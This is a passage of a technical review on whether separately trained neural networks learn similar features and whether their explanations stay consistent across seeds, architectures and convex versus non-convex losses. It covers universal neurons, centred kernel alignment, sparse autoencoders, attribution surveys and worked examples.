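Equally good solutions can differ in how readable they are in small networks, but they might not in large networks trained on real data. Many researchers expect separately trained networks to learn much the same internal features. If they do, an explanation that works for one network should work about as well for another, and explainability should vary little between training runs.

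This expectation is a form of the universality hypothesis. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define a feature as a direction in the space of a network's activations, which are the values its neurons take. A circuit is the smallest set of connected features that performs a given task. A feature can coincide with a single neuron or be spread over many, so two networks may share a feature without having matching neurons.

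### The case for convergence

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different initial weights. Their accuracies were almost identical, between 58.65% and 58.84%. To compare two networks, they showed both the same images and correlated each unit in one with every unit in the same layer of the other. A correlation of 1 means that two units' activations rise and fall together across images, even if their scales differ.

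Li and colleagues then paired the units in two ways. One method gave each unit its best match, even if several units shared a partner, while the other used each partner only once. For most units in the first layer, both methods gave the same partner. Correlations in this layer ranged from about 0.3 for the worst matches to nearly 1 for the best. Agreement was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth. They concluded that the networks share a core of features, but each also learns some rarer features that the others lack.

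Some units may lack a close match in another network only because the two networks divide the same information differently. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that uses six units to represent faces and another that uses five. Pairing the units one to one leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner, even though both groups represent faces equally well. Li and colleagues found that groups of units in different networks often covered the same subspace, or set of directions, while the individual units differed.

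The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024) goes further. As Trott (2025) explains in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, it predicts that representations become more alike as models grow and train on more data. Trott adds that larger models might then also converge on similar mechanisms. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) offers some support, but the evidence comes from models' predictions, which can be alike even when their internals differ. Late in training, the predictions of larger models with different seeds became more alike again, which never happened in smaller models.

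### Why similar layers can have different neurons

Researchers often compare whole layers with an index called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $X$ be a table of network A's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let $Y$ be the same for network B. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version of the index is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

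where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator combines the relationships between every neuron in A and every neuron in B, and the denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that rotating a layer's activations leaves CKA unchanged.

For example, suppose neuron $A_1$ in network A responds to wheels and neuron $A_2$ responds to faces, each with an activation of 1 when its feature is present and −1 when it is absent. Network B has the same activations rotated by 45°, so that $B_1 = (A_1 + A_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $B_2 = (A_2 - A_1)/\sqrt{2}$.

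| Picture | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel and face | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Wheel only | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Face only | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Neither | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Each neuron in A has a correlation of only 0.71 or −0.71 with each neuron in B, so none has a close match. But the four entries of $Y^\top X$ are all 2.83 or −2.83, and their squares add up to 32. CKA's denominator is also 32, so CKA is 1, the highest possible score.

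An analyst who interprets single neurons can label A1 "wheels" and A2 "faces". B1 has no such simple label, because it is high for pictures with both objects, negative for pictures with neither, and zero for pictures with only one. However, a linear classifier trained on the whole layer can detect wheels equally well in both networks, since $(B_1 - B_2)/\sqrt{2}$ equals A1. Two layers with a perfect CKA score can therefore be equally easy to explain with linear classifiers but not by interpreting single neurons.

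Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) point out in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* that in a purely linear network, the next layer can undo any rotation, so the output and the loss stay the same. Real networks apply a non-linear function such as ReLU to each neuron separately, which makes many rotations impossible to undo. When Brown and colleagues randomly rotated a layer of an image classifier with 92% accuracy, froze it and retrained the later layers, accuracy fell considerably. When they rotated and froze several successive layers, it fell about as much as if those layers had never been trained.

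The directions of individual neurons therefore matter, but training does not always find the same ones. Brown and colleagues paired the neurons of separately trained networks as well as possible and found that making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved the average match. Two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones, except when the networks were very narrow. Many sets of directions evidently allow good performance, though a random rotation of a good set usually doesn't. The match improved considerably when two networks shared their first two blocks of layers, which suggests that much of the mismatch begins early in the network.

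### Neurons shared by GPT-2 models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons in five versions of GPT-2, an early language model, that differed in their random seed. They recorded activations over 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron $i$ in one model, they found the most closely correlated neuron in each of the other models $m$ and calculated its excess correlation:

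$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron, and $\bar{\rho}$ is the correlation with a neuron from a randomly rotated copy of the layer. Subtracting this baseline removes the agreement that arises only because both layers contain similar information. If a neuron's best matches average 0.80 in the real layers and 0.25 in the rotated ones, its excess correlation is 0.55.

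Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold for which they claim no special justification. In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) passed, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family. The share fell from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, though it would be expected to rise if larger models converged neuron by neuron. But size may not be the cause, since Pythia-160M is close to GPT-2 small in size and has a much lower share. They leave the question open.

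As expected, many universal neurons are easier to interpret than other neurons. Some activate for a particular word, others for text about medicine or for places in Canada. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a universal neuron responds most strongly to the letter on its own and less strongly to words that begin with it. Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect of monosemantic neurons, while the activations of other neurons typically follow a bell curve.

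Gurnee and colleagues inspected universal neurons by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests to classify them, but they did not report how often the remaining neurons would pass the same tests. Without that figure, the two groups can't be compared fairly. A bell curve of activations is consistent with a neuron being polysemantic but doesn't prove it. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that some apparent duplicates may share only their most common feature and differ in rarer ones.

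Some neurons in the later layers raise the probability of a recognisable group of words, such as years, and others lower it. Gurnee and colleagues identified both kinds from their outgoing weights in all five GPT-2 medium models, and found that the proportion of each kind changed from layer to layer in nearly the same way in every model. By this measure, the models had about the same number of readable neurons, although few individual neurons matched from one model to another.

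*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed the five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through to 5.71% at three quarters, and over 80% of neurons universal at one point stayed universal later. These figures depend heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as universal. At three quarters of training, the share is 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6.

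Silencing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while silencing non-universal neurons changed them very little. It is unclear how many non-universal neurons Nandan and colleagues silenced, because the paper describes them once as a control group and elsewhere as all the non-universal neurons. If they silenced all of them, about 95% of the neurons would be nearly dispensable, which would be very surprising. The result suggests that universal neurons are important, but it is weak evidence that the others are not.

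### Language models trained many times

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection of retrained language models for this purpose. It added 45 training runs to an existing family of models, giving ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model, where the loss rose abruptly during training and performance fell.

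Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations, for seven properties, including parts of speech, the names of people and places, and the topic of a text. How well the probes worked, and when in the networks' training they began to work, varied little between seeds. Because each network had its own probe, which could adapt to a rotation of the activations, the result shows that the networks contain similar information in similarly accessible form, but not that they have similar neurons.

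The models' answers to multiple-choice questions agreed less well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.5 between seeds. If answers were spread evenly over four options, two models with this kappa would give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Some of their internal differences may therefore arise because the models compute different functions.

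Attention in a transformer is divided among several heads, each of which draws on a different selection of earlier tokens. Trott used the PolyPythias models to look for one common type, heads that attend mainly to the token immediately before the current one, in nine seeds of four model sizes. These heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run, after about 1,000 training steps, but their position varied. In the smallest model, they formed in the third layer in some runs and in the fourth in others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the predictions.

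The induction circuit continues repeated patterns using two kinds of attention head, previous-token heads and induction heads. If a text contains "b c" and later "b", the circuit predicts "c". A previous-token head adds to the representation of "c" the information that "b" came before it. When "b" occurs again, an induction head in a later layer uses that information to attend to "c" and copies "c" to the output.

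Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, tested where this circuit forms in a model with 144 heads. They trained the network three times from the same initial weights, except in the layers that handle tokens, and also varied the order of the text and how words were split into tokens. In another experiment, they started with a network already trained on English text and reset its token-handling layers before each of the three runs. The last column of the table gives the average share of heads of that type found in either of two runs that were found in both.

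| Initial network | Type of head | Positions used in any run | Positions used in all three | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Previous-token | 10 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Random | Induction | 12 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Trained on English | Previous-token | 6 | 2 | 0.44 |
| Trained on English | Induction | 4 | 3 | 0.83 |

With random initial weights, no induction head formed in the same place in any two runs, so knowing the heads' positions in one model doesn't help locate them in another. But this doesn't necessarily make the circuit harder to find or explain in either model. Fittschen and colleagues used the same test to locate the heads in every run. They fed the model a sequence of random tokens twice and measured which tokens each head attended to during the repeat.

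Bali and colleagues compared attention heads more broadly, using a method that doesn't require knowing what the heads do. They trained small language models of 26 designs, usually 50 times each. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each other model, then averaged these similarities. A score of 1 means that every other model has a head with an identical pattern. In one eight-layer design, the average score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models.

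Bali and colleagues changed the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, from Adam to AdamW, which also shrinks the weights a little at each step. In the deeper models, this made attention heads considerably more similar across seeds, while the models predicted text almost equally well. A routine training choice can therefore affect how far circuits recur without much effect on performance. Bali and colleagues did not test whether the circuits also became easier to explain.

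They report that the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, is much more stable than the heads. Part of this contrast may arise because they compared residual streams with CKA, which ignores rotations, but compared heads by the direct similarity of their attention patterns. *Logic Before Language* (2026) uses CKA to compare the layers within each model. The pattern of which layers resemble each other correlated at about 0.99 across three seeds. But the study never compares a layer in one model with a layer in another, so two models could have the same pattern even if their features were entirely different.

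The evidence for convergence is thus strongest for a network's overall organisation and weakest for its individual parts. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) similarly reports that four training runs of one small model, each with a different random seed, produced much the same large-scale structure but differed in how one part of it developed.

### Several explanations of one network

Differences between explanations don't always come from the networks. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features in polysemantic neurons, produce different results when applied repeatedly to the same network. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions $d_k$ and approximates each vector of activations $h$ with a few of them:

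$$h \approx b + \sum_k c_k d_k, \quad \text{with most } c_k = 0$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $c_k$ is the strength of entry $k$. In the rotation example, a dictionary with one direction for wheels and another for faces would describe both networks equally well. Sparse autoencoders could therefore remove some of the differences in explainability that appear when an analyst examines single neurons.

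A sparse autoencoder is itself a neural network with random initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several on the same activations from one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of about 131,000 features, and only about 30% of them were shared across seeds. They found the same problem in other models and layers, though its extent depended on the type of autoencoder. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

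A limited dictionary is one possible reason. Suppose a language model represents Lisbon and Porto separately, the two appear equally often, and the dictionary has room for only one more entry. Adding either city reduces the error by the same amount, so chance can determine which one the autoencoder learns, even though the language model represents both.

Comparing sparse-autoencoder features between two language models therefore requires a baseline. If autoencoders trained on the same model share only 30% of their features, then a 30% overlap between two models is no evidence that the models differ. Training several autoencoders on each model provides this baseline, as repeated runs do for LIME.

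Circuit explanations have a similar problem even when no random seed is involved. Suppose two hidden neurons both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the network outputs "yes" if their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing either neuron leaves every output the same, so either one alone is a circuit that reproduces the behaviour. The network uses both, but a search for the smallest sufficient circuit could return either one.

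In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues found that many incompatible explanations fitted the same behaviour, even after causal checks. They used networks and logical tasks simple enough to list every candidate explanation. Different circuits could account for the same behaviour, and a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. When they started from possible algorithms and looked for matching activations, several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit in several places. For example, a network could compute "exactly one input is on" as "at least one but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

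A network can have several explanations and still be easy to explain. The network with two copying neurons has two equally short explanations, and both predict its behaviour perfectly. Having more than one explanation becomes a problem when someone wants to know which mechanism the network uses, or takes two different explanations as proof that two networks work differently.

### How far convergence limits differences in explainability

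Networks that learn similar representations should be about equally easy to explain with methods that read whole layers and can adapt to a rotation, such as probes. The PolyPythias results support this. Similar representations do not guarantee the same for methods that interpret single neurons. Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks had equal loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons.

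Two networks can have entirely different neurons and still contain equal numbers of readable ones, as the layer-by-layer proportions in the five GPT-2 medium models suggest. The low share of matching neurons in GPT-2 therefore isn't evidence of a comparable difference in readability between real language models. The GPT-2 models differed only in their random seed, whereas Jermyn and colleagues changed the learning rate or the starting biases. Training settings may therefore affect readability more than the seed does, although five models and one kind of neuron are weak evidence for this.

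None of these studies of retrained language models scores each model on how faithfully and simply a method explains it. Most of the models have fewer than 500 million parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones. Even if training runs converged completely, the resulting networks would be equally explainable but could all be hard to explain.

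## Surveys of published models

Developers have released many trained networks, so researchers can compare their explainability without training any themselves. They apply one explanation method to every network, score the explanations, and compare the scores with the networks' accuracy. Unlike most retraining experiments, these surveys measure how good the explanations are, not just whether they agree.

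The design's weakness is that two released networks usually differ in training data, size and training recipe, as well as in the solution that training reached. Developers also tend to release only one run of each network, so a survey can rarely show how much of a difference comes from the random seed.

### Vision transformers

Schaffer and colleagues applied token decoding to 25 released vision transformers that classify images. Using PartImageNet++, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, they calculated for each model the share of images in which the patches on the object scored higher for the correct class than the background did. By their thresholds, 19 models were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted.

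The table shows eight of them. B and S stand for the "base" and "small" sizes, and the last number is the width of a patch in pixels. ImageNet-1k is the standard training set of 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-21k is a larger collection.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Images with object above background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | 91.9% | 98.7% |
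| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k, sharpness-aware | 92.4% | 6.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet-1k | 87.3% | 97.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet-1k, sharpness-aware | 89.1% | 14.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet-1k | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | ImageNet-1k | 90.6% | 1.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | 95.6% | 92.2% |

The standard ViT-B/16 in the first row and the sharpness-aware one differ by 1.2 points in accuracy, but the standard network had more training data. The network in the second row is a better comparison because it was trained on the same data as the sharpness-aware one and is only half a point less accurate. DeiT-B and DeiT-S are a poor match because they differ in size and are five points apart in accuracy. DeiT-S is much closer to the ViT-S/16, which is the same size, had the same training set and is within a point in accuracy, yet almost all of its maps are inverted.

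These accuracies come from the PartImageNet++ photographs, on which the networks may do better than on ordinary test images. One classifier, DINOv2-B/14, scored 92.1% on these photographs and 84.3% on the standard ImageNet validation images. The photographs may be easier than average, or some may have been in the training data. Networks that are equally accurate on these photographs could therefore differ more in accuracy on unseen images.

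Sharpness-aware minimisation moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights. It therefore favours regions where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

Both networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation are inverted, while all 12 of the other ViT classifiers are aligned, which suggests that the optimiser matters. But the ordinary ImageNet-1k networks in the table come from a series trained with extra data augmentation and regularisation, so the optimiser may not be the only difference. Each network is also a single run, and on synthetic data, changing only the seed sometimes inverted the maps. DeiT-S shows that inversion can also occur without sharpness-aware minimisation. To isolate the optimiser's effect, someone would have to train the same network several times with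 each optimiser and keep everything else fixed.

Schaffer and colleagues ruled out one trivial cause, differences in token length. A patch's score depends on both the length and the direction of its token, so if the scores are negative, longer tokens on the object could lower the object's score below the background's. When they compared only directions, the share rose only from 6.4% to 8.4% for the sharpness-aware ViT-B/16 and fell from 1.4% to 1.3% for DeiT-S.

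Since an analyst can reverse inverted maps, the gap between 98.7% and 6.4% overstates the difference in explainability. Maps from the two unexplainable classifiers are harder to correct. Both classifiers are versions of DINOv2-L/14, which was pretrained on unlabeled images. One has the same accuracy as a ViT-L/16, 93.2%, but the object outscores the background in only 41.1% of its images, compared with 97.8% for the ViT. In the other version's second-to-last layer, the maps were inverted for animals and unexplainable for other objects, so no single rule for reading them would work for both groups.

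Released contrastive networks, such as CLIP, were inverted in all 41 cases, with shares between 1.5% and 22.5%. Schaffer and colleagues suspected that the cause was the usual contrastive loss, which compares each image with every caption in a batch. But a network they trained with a different loss, which judges each image-caption pair separately, was also inverted. More training data and longer training usually strengthened the inversion. But some of their small contrastive networks trained on synthetic images were aligned, so the contrastive task doesn't make inversion inevitable.

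### The last layer

Attributions can differ greatly between networks that are identical except for their final layer. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) took image networks trained in several ways, froze all but the final classification layer, and trained that layer with two different losses.

One was cross-entropy, the usual $-\log p$ loss calculated from softmax probabilities. As the logit-shift examples showed, it doesn't change if the same amount is added to every logit. The other was binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and so penalises a high logit for any wrong class. With one right and one wrong class, the two losses behave like this:

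| Logit of right class | Logit of wrong class | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0.018 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.018 | 3.05 |

Gairola and colleagues scored the attributions by combining images of different classes into a grid and explaining the logit for one class at a time. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the image of that class. For example, if the positive attributions total 50 and that image receives 40, the score is 80%.

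They first constructed two final layers that differed only by a shift of the logits. In their example, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 65.7% with one layer and 11.9% with the other. To find out what training does, they trained the final layer of a ResNet-50 with each loss:

| | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.5% | 75.6% |
| Score with layer-wise relevance propagation | 9% | 32% |
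| Score with Integrated Gradients | 14% | 28% |
| Score with input × gradient | 10% | 18% |
| Score with GradCAM | 16% | 42% |

GradCAM builds its heatmap from the last convolutional layer, which still has a rough spatial layout of the image. All four methods located the right image better after training with binary cross-entropy, with almost no change in the networks' accuracy. The gain was even larger for DINO, a network pre-trained without labels. Its score with layer-wise relevance propagation rose from 52% to 92%, while its accuracy fell by 0.6 points. However, GradCAM and input × gradient did not improve consistently on standard networks pre-trained without labels.

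The grid score measures whether an attribution falls on the right image, not whether it is faithful in other respects. Gairola and colleagues also deleted pixels, starting with those the attribution ranked least important, and measured how stable the prediction remained. On standard networks, binary cross-entropy consistently improved the results of this test for layer-wise relevance propagation, but results for the other methods were mixed.

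Training a single linear layer on frozen features is a convex problem with either loss. The large differences in the table must therefore come from changing the loss, which changes which solutions count as good, and not from separate local minima in that layer's loss landscape. Gairola and colleagues found that the choice of loss affected attributions more than how the rest of the network was pre-trained, so a survey of attribution quality may largely reflect how developers trained the last layer.

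### Units that people can recognise

An older line of surveys counts how many of a network's units respond to something recognisable. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the count with a collection of images in which people had labelled 1,197 visual concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. For each unit, they highlighted the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these regions with the labelled ones:

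$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{area in both the highlighted and the labelled region}}{\text{area in either region}}$$

If a unit highlights 100 pixels, wheels cover 300, and 40 pixels are in both, the score is 40/360, or 0.11. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04, a lenient threshold. A layer's score was the number of different concepts for which it had a detector.

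Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The number of concepts with a detector in that layer fell by 80%, even though the next step can undo the rotation and leave the network's outputs unchanged. This was early evidence that accuracy does not determine how readable a network's units are, although the rotated network was constructed rather than trained.

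Bau and colleagues also retrained AlexNet. Three repeats with new random initial weights all had accuracy close to 50.0% and about as many detectors as the original. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer during training, gave a similar accuracy, 50.5%, but significantly fewer detectors. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the units. As in the GPT-2 models, the seed seems to have little effect on how many units are readable, but a routine training choice can change the number considerably.

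Their method can only find concepts that are in the labelled collection. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, avoided this limit by testing people's understanding directly. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly or not at all, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people took part, and the tests covered 767 units in nine networks.

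With natural images as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to understand. None was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. These results suggest that published networks differ less in how readable their units are than in their token-decoding maps.

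The 80% figure overstates how understandable the units are, because the two new images were the most extreme ones available. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, which are still very strong. People did much worse, so they had understood the units' strongest responses but not their general behaviour.

A year later, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. The model chooses between the new images by comparing them with the examples. Its scores correlated with the human results at 0.80 for individual units and 0.98 for whole networks. With it, they tested more than 70 million units in 835 networks.

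The average score ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, but the correlation was about −0.5, so a linear relationship with accuracy explains about a quarter of the variation between networks (the square of the correlation). Networks of similar accuracy can therefore have different scores, though the survey doesn't separate the effects of architecture, data, training recipe and chance.

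The ranking also depends on how one measures readability. Bau and colleagues found fewer concepts in GoogLeNet than in VGG and ResNet networks. They counted the different concepts in each layer, which gave layers with more units an advantage. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over units, which removes that advantage.

### Do more accurate networks have better explanations?

*Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, a University of Waikato study by Jia, Frank and colleagues, found the opposite relationship with accuracy. The researchers trained seven well-known image networks on two tasks: identifying 200 kinds of bird, and detecting kahikatea, a New Zealand tree. They explained each network with four attribution methods and compared the heatmaps with regions that people had marked. Their score is the probability that a random pixel inside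 the marked region has a higher attribution than one outside it, so a heatmap unrelated to the region scores about 0.5.

More accurate networks tended to have better scores, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.75 for the birds and between 0.67 and 0.79 for the trees. If accuracy determined explanation quality, equally accurate networks would have equally good explanations, and there would be little difference left to attribute to their being different solutions.

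The study's own results show that this isn't so. On the tree task, Inception-V3 and ResNet-18 had the same accuracy of 95.4%, or 103 of the 108 test images. ResNet-18 nevertheless scored 0.563 with one of the gradient methods and Inception-V3 only 0.472. On the bird task, the accuracies of two other networks were close and the gap in explanation quality was larger:

| Bird task | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 |
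|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.5% | 71.7% |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.681 | 0.522 |
| Guided GradCAM | 0.622 | 0.526 |
| Backpropagation | 0.657 | 0.591 |
| GradientShap | 0.644 | 0.650 |

VGG-11 was slightly more accurate, but its explanations were clearly worse with three of the four methods. The fourth, GradientShap, a relative of SHAP, showed almost no difference, so the gap depends on the explanation method. The two networks have different architectures, so the result doesn't show that two runs of the same architecture would differ as much.

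The overall correlation is also uncertain. With only seven networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only one of the eight does. On the bird task, the relationship depends heavily on AlexNet, which was only 49.5% accurate and had poor explanations. Without AlexNet, the correlation for saliency falls from 0.62 to about 0.13, and the one for GradientShap becomes negative.

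As further support for their claim, Jia and colleagues report that explanation quality generally rose with accuracy over 50 rounds of training in all seven networks. But this compares a partly trained network with a better-trained one, so it isn't evidence about networks of equal accuracy.

Zimmermann and colleagues found the reverse when they tracked a ResNet-50 through training. The readability of its units peaked after the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy rose. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise. Both trends can occur in the same network, because a heatmap can come to highlight the bird while it becomes harder to say what the units that produce it detect.

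## Experiments on the loss landscape and what non-convexity adds

Retraining a neural network often changes its explanations, but the non-convexity of its loss may not be the reason. One way to test this is to retrain models whose loss is convex and see whether their explanations still vary. Another is to measure the loss at points between separately trained networks and see whether regions of high loss separate networks that work differently.

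### One minimum and many good models

A loss is strictly convex if, between any two different weight settings, it lies below the straight line joining its values at those settings. Such a loss has at most one minimum, because if two settings tied for the lowest loss, the point halfway between them would have an even lower one. Every training run that converges fully therefore ends at the same weights, and a deterministic explanation method gives the same explanation whatever the seed.

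The Rashomon set can be wide all the same. Suppose again that $y = x_1 + x_2$, where each feature has variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. If $\rho$ is below 1, the squared error of a linear model is strictly convex and its only minimum is at weights (1, 1). The weights $(1 + d, 1 - d)$ add an error of

$$d^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1 - x_2) = 2d^2(1 - \rho),$$

which is tiny when the correlation is high. With a tolerance of 0.05, the set reaches this far:

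| Correlation | Largest $d$ | Most lopsided weights in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) |
| 0.99 | 1.58 | (2.58, −0.58) |
| 0.999 | 5 | (6, −4) |

At a correlation of 0.99, the set already contains models in which raising $x_2$ lowers the output. No fully converged run would return one of them, so the models in a retraining experiment would agree perfectly.

Real training often stops before it converges, and then the seed can matter even here. With a correlation of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent shrinks the unwanted difference between the two weights by only 0.2%. A run that starts at (0.5, −0.5) has weights of about (1.41, 0.59) after 100 steps. The excess error is then about 0.003, so the run looks finished, but $x_1$ appears more than twice as important as $x_2$.

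When the loss is non-convex, training runs with different starting weights can end at different solutions, however long they train. Suppose a network with a single neuron, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, is trained to output 1 for both $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. If $w$ is positive, the network outputs $w$ at $x = 1$ and 0 at $x = -1$, so the average squared error is $((w-1)^2 + 1)/2$. This is lowest at $w = 1$, where it equals 0.5. By symmetry, the error is also 0.5 at $w = -1$, but it rises to 1 at $w = 0$, between the two minima. A run therefore ends at $w = 1$ if its starting weight is positive and at $w = -1$ if it is negative. At the input $x = 1$, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is 1 for the first network and 0 for the second.

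Non-convexity is therefore one way the seed can have a lasting effect on an explanation, but not the only one. The loss in the duplicate-feature example is convex, yet the seed's effect is still permanent because the minima form a flat line.

### Convex models as controls

In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) retrained models with convex and non-convex losses and looked for patterns in their explanations. The non-convex models were networks with two hidden layers of 100 and 50 units. The convex models were logistic regressions with a penalty on the squared weights, which makes the loss strictly convex. Bensmail trained both kinds of model to recognise malignant tumours from 30 measurements, using data on 569 cases, and also trained the networks to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using data on about 32,000 people.

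Bensmail described each trained model by one list of scores, its SHAP values averaged over test examples near the boundary between the two classes. A clustering program then grouped the models by the direction of these lists, ignoring their overall magnitude. If no grouping was clear enough, Bensmail treated the models as having a single pattern of explanation.

| Model and task | What varied between runs | Patterns found |
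|---|---|---|
| Network, tumours | seed | 1 |
| Network, incomes | seed | 2 |
| Logistic regression, tumours | nothing that affects the minimum | 1 |
| Logistic regression, tumours | strength of the penalty | 2 |

Logistic regression with a fixed penalty gave a single pattern, as it must, because it has only one minimum. Bensmail reports the same result for a synthetic control, where several patterns reappeared once the penalty varied. These runs are useful mainly as a check that the clustering doesn't split identical models into separate groups.

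Bensmail takes the last row as evidence that even convex models can have multiple explanations. They can, but changing the penalty changes the loss, so the models aren't different minima of one landscape. A small calculation shows how the minimum moves. Suppose $y = x_1$, the two features have a correlation of 0.9, and the loss is the squared error plus $\lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Best weights | Importance of $x_1$ relative to $x_2$ |
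|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | only $x_1$ matters |
| 0.1 | (0.73, 0.23) | 3.2 times |
| 1 | (0.37, 0.28) | 1.3 times |

As the penalty gets stronger, the weight spreads over correlated features and the explanation changes gradually. Bensmail found a similar gradual change in the tumour data. Colouring the explanations by penalty strength showed that the two apparent groups were halves of one continuous curve.

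This raises doubt about the two patterns in the income networks, because the clustering program can evidently divide a continuum into two groups. The silhouette score, which measures how well two groups separate, ranged from 0.41 to 0.57 for these networks across five ways of splitting the data. Points spread evenly along a line and cut in the middle would score higher, at about 0.63. Bensmail also plotted the explanations from one data split and reports two clearly separate groups, which is better evidence than the score.

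The income networks differed enough for an analyst to notice, whether or not the groups are truly separate. Capital gains had a strongly negative score in some networks and only a weakly negative one in others, and the importance of age and marital status also varied. For one person, two networks each predicted a probability of 0.500, but their explanations clearly differed. The smaller group contained roughly 34% to 41% of the 200 runs in each split, so neither pattern was rare. Accuracy hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points.

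The two sets of networks had the same architecture, training procedure and sources of randomness, and both had a non-convex loss, but only the income networks split into two patterns. Non-convexity is therefore not enough to produce distinct patterns of explanation, because the data must also allow more than one good solution.

### Support vector machines

The other convex control comes from Watson and colleagues, whose support vector machines had a consistency score of 0.94, while the neural networks scored close to 0. The support vector machines were less accurate, at 94.1% compared with 98% to 99% for most of the digit-recognition networks. Lower accuracy can't explain the gap, because a small network called GaborNet, whose first layer can only use wave-like filters, was 95.0% accurate and had a consistency score of 0.

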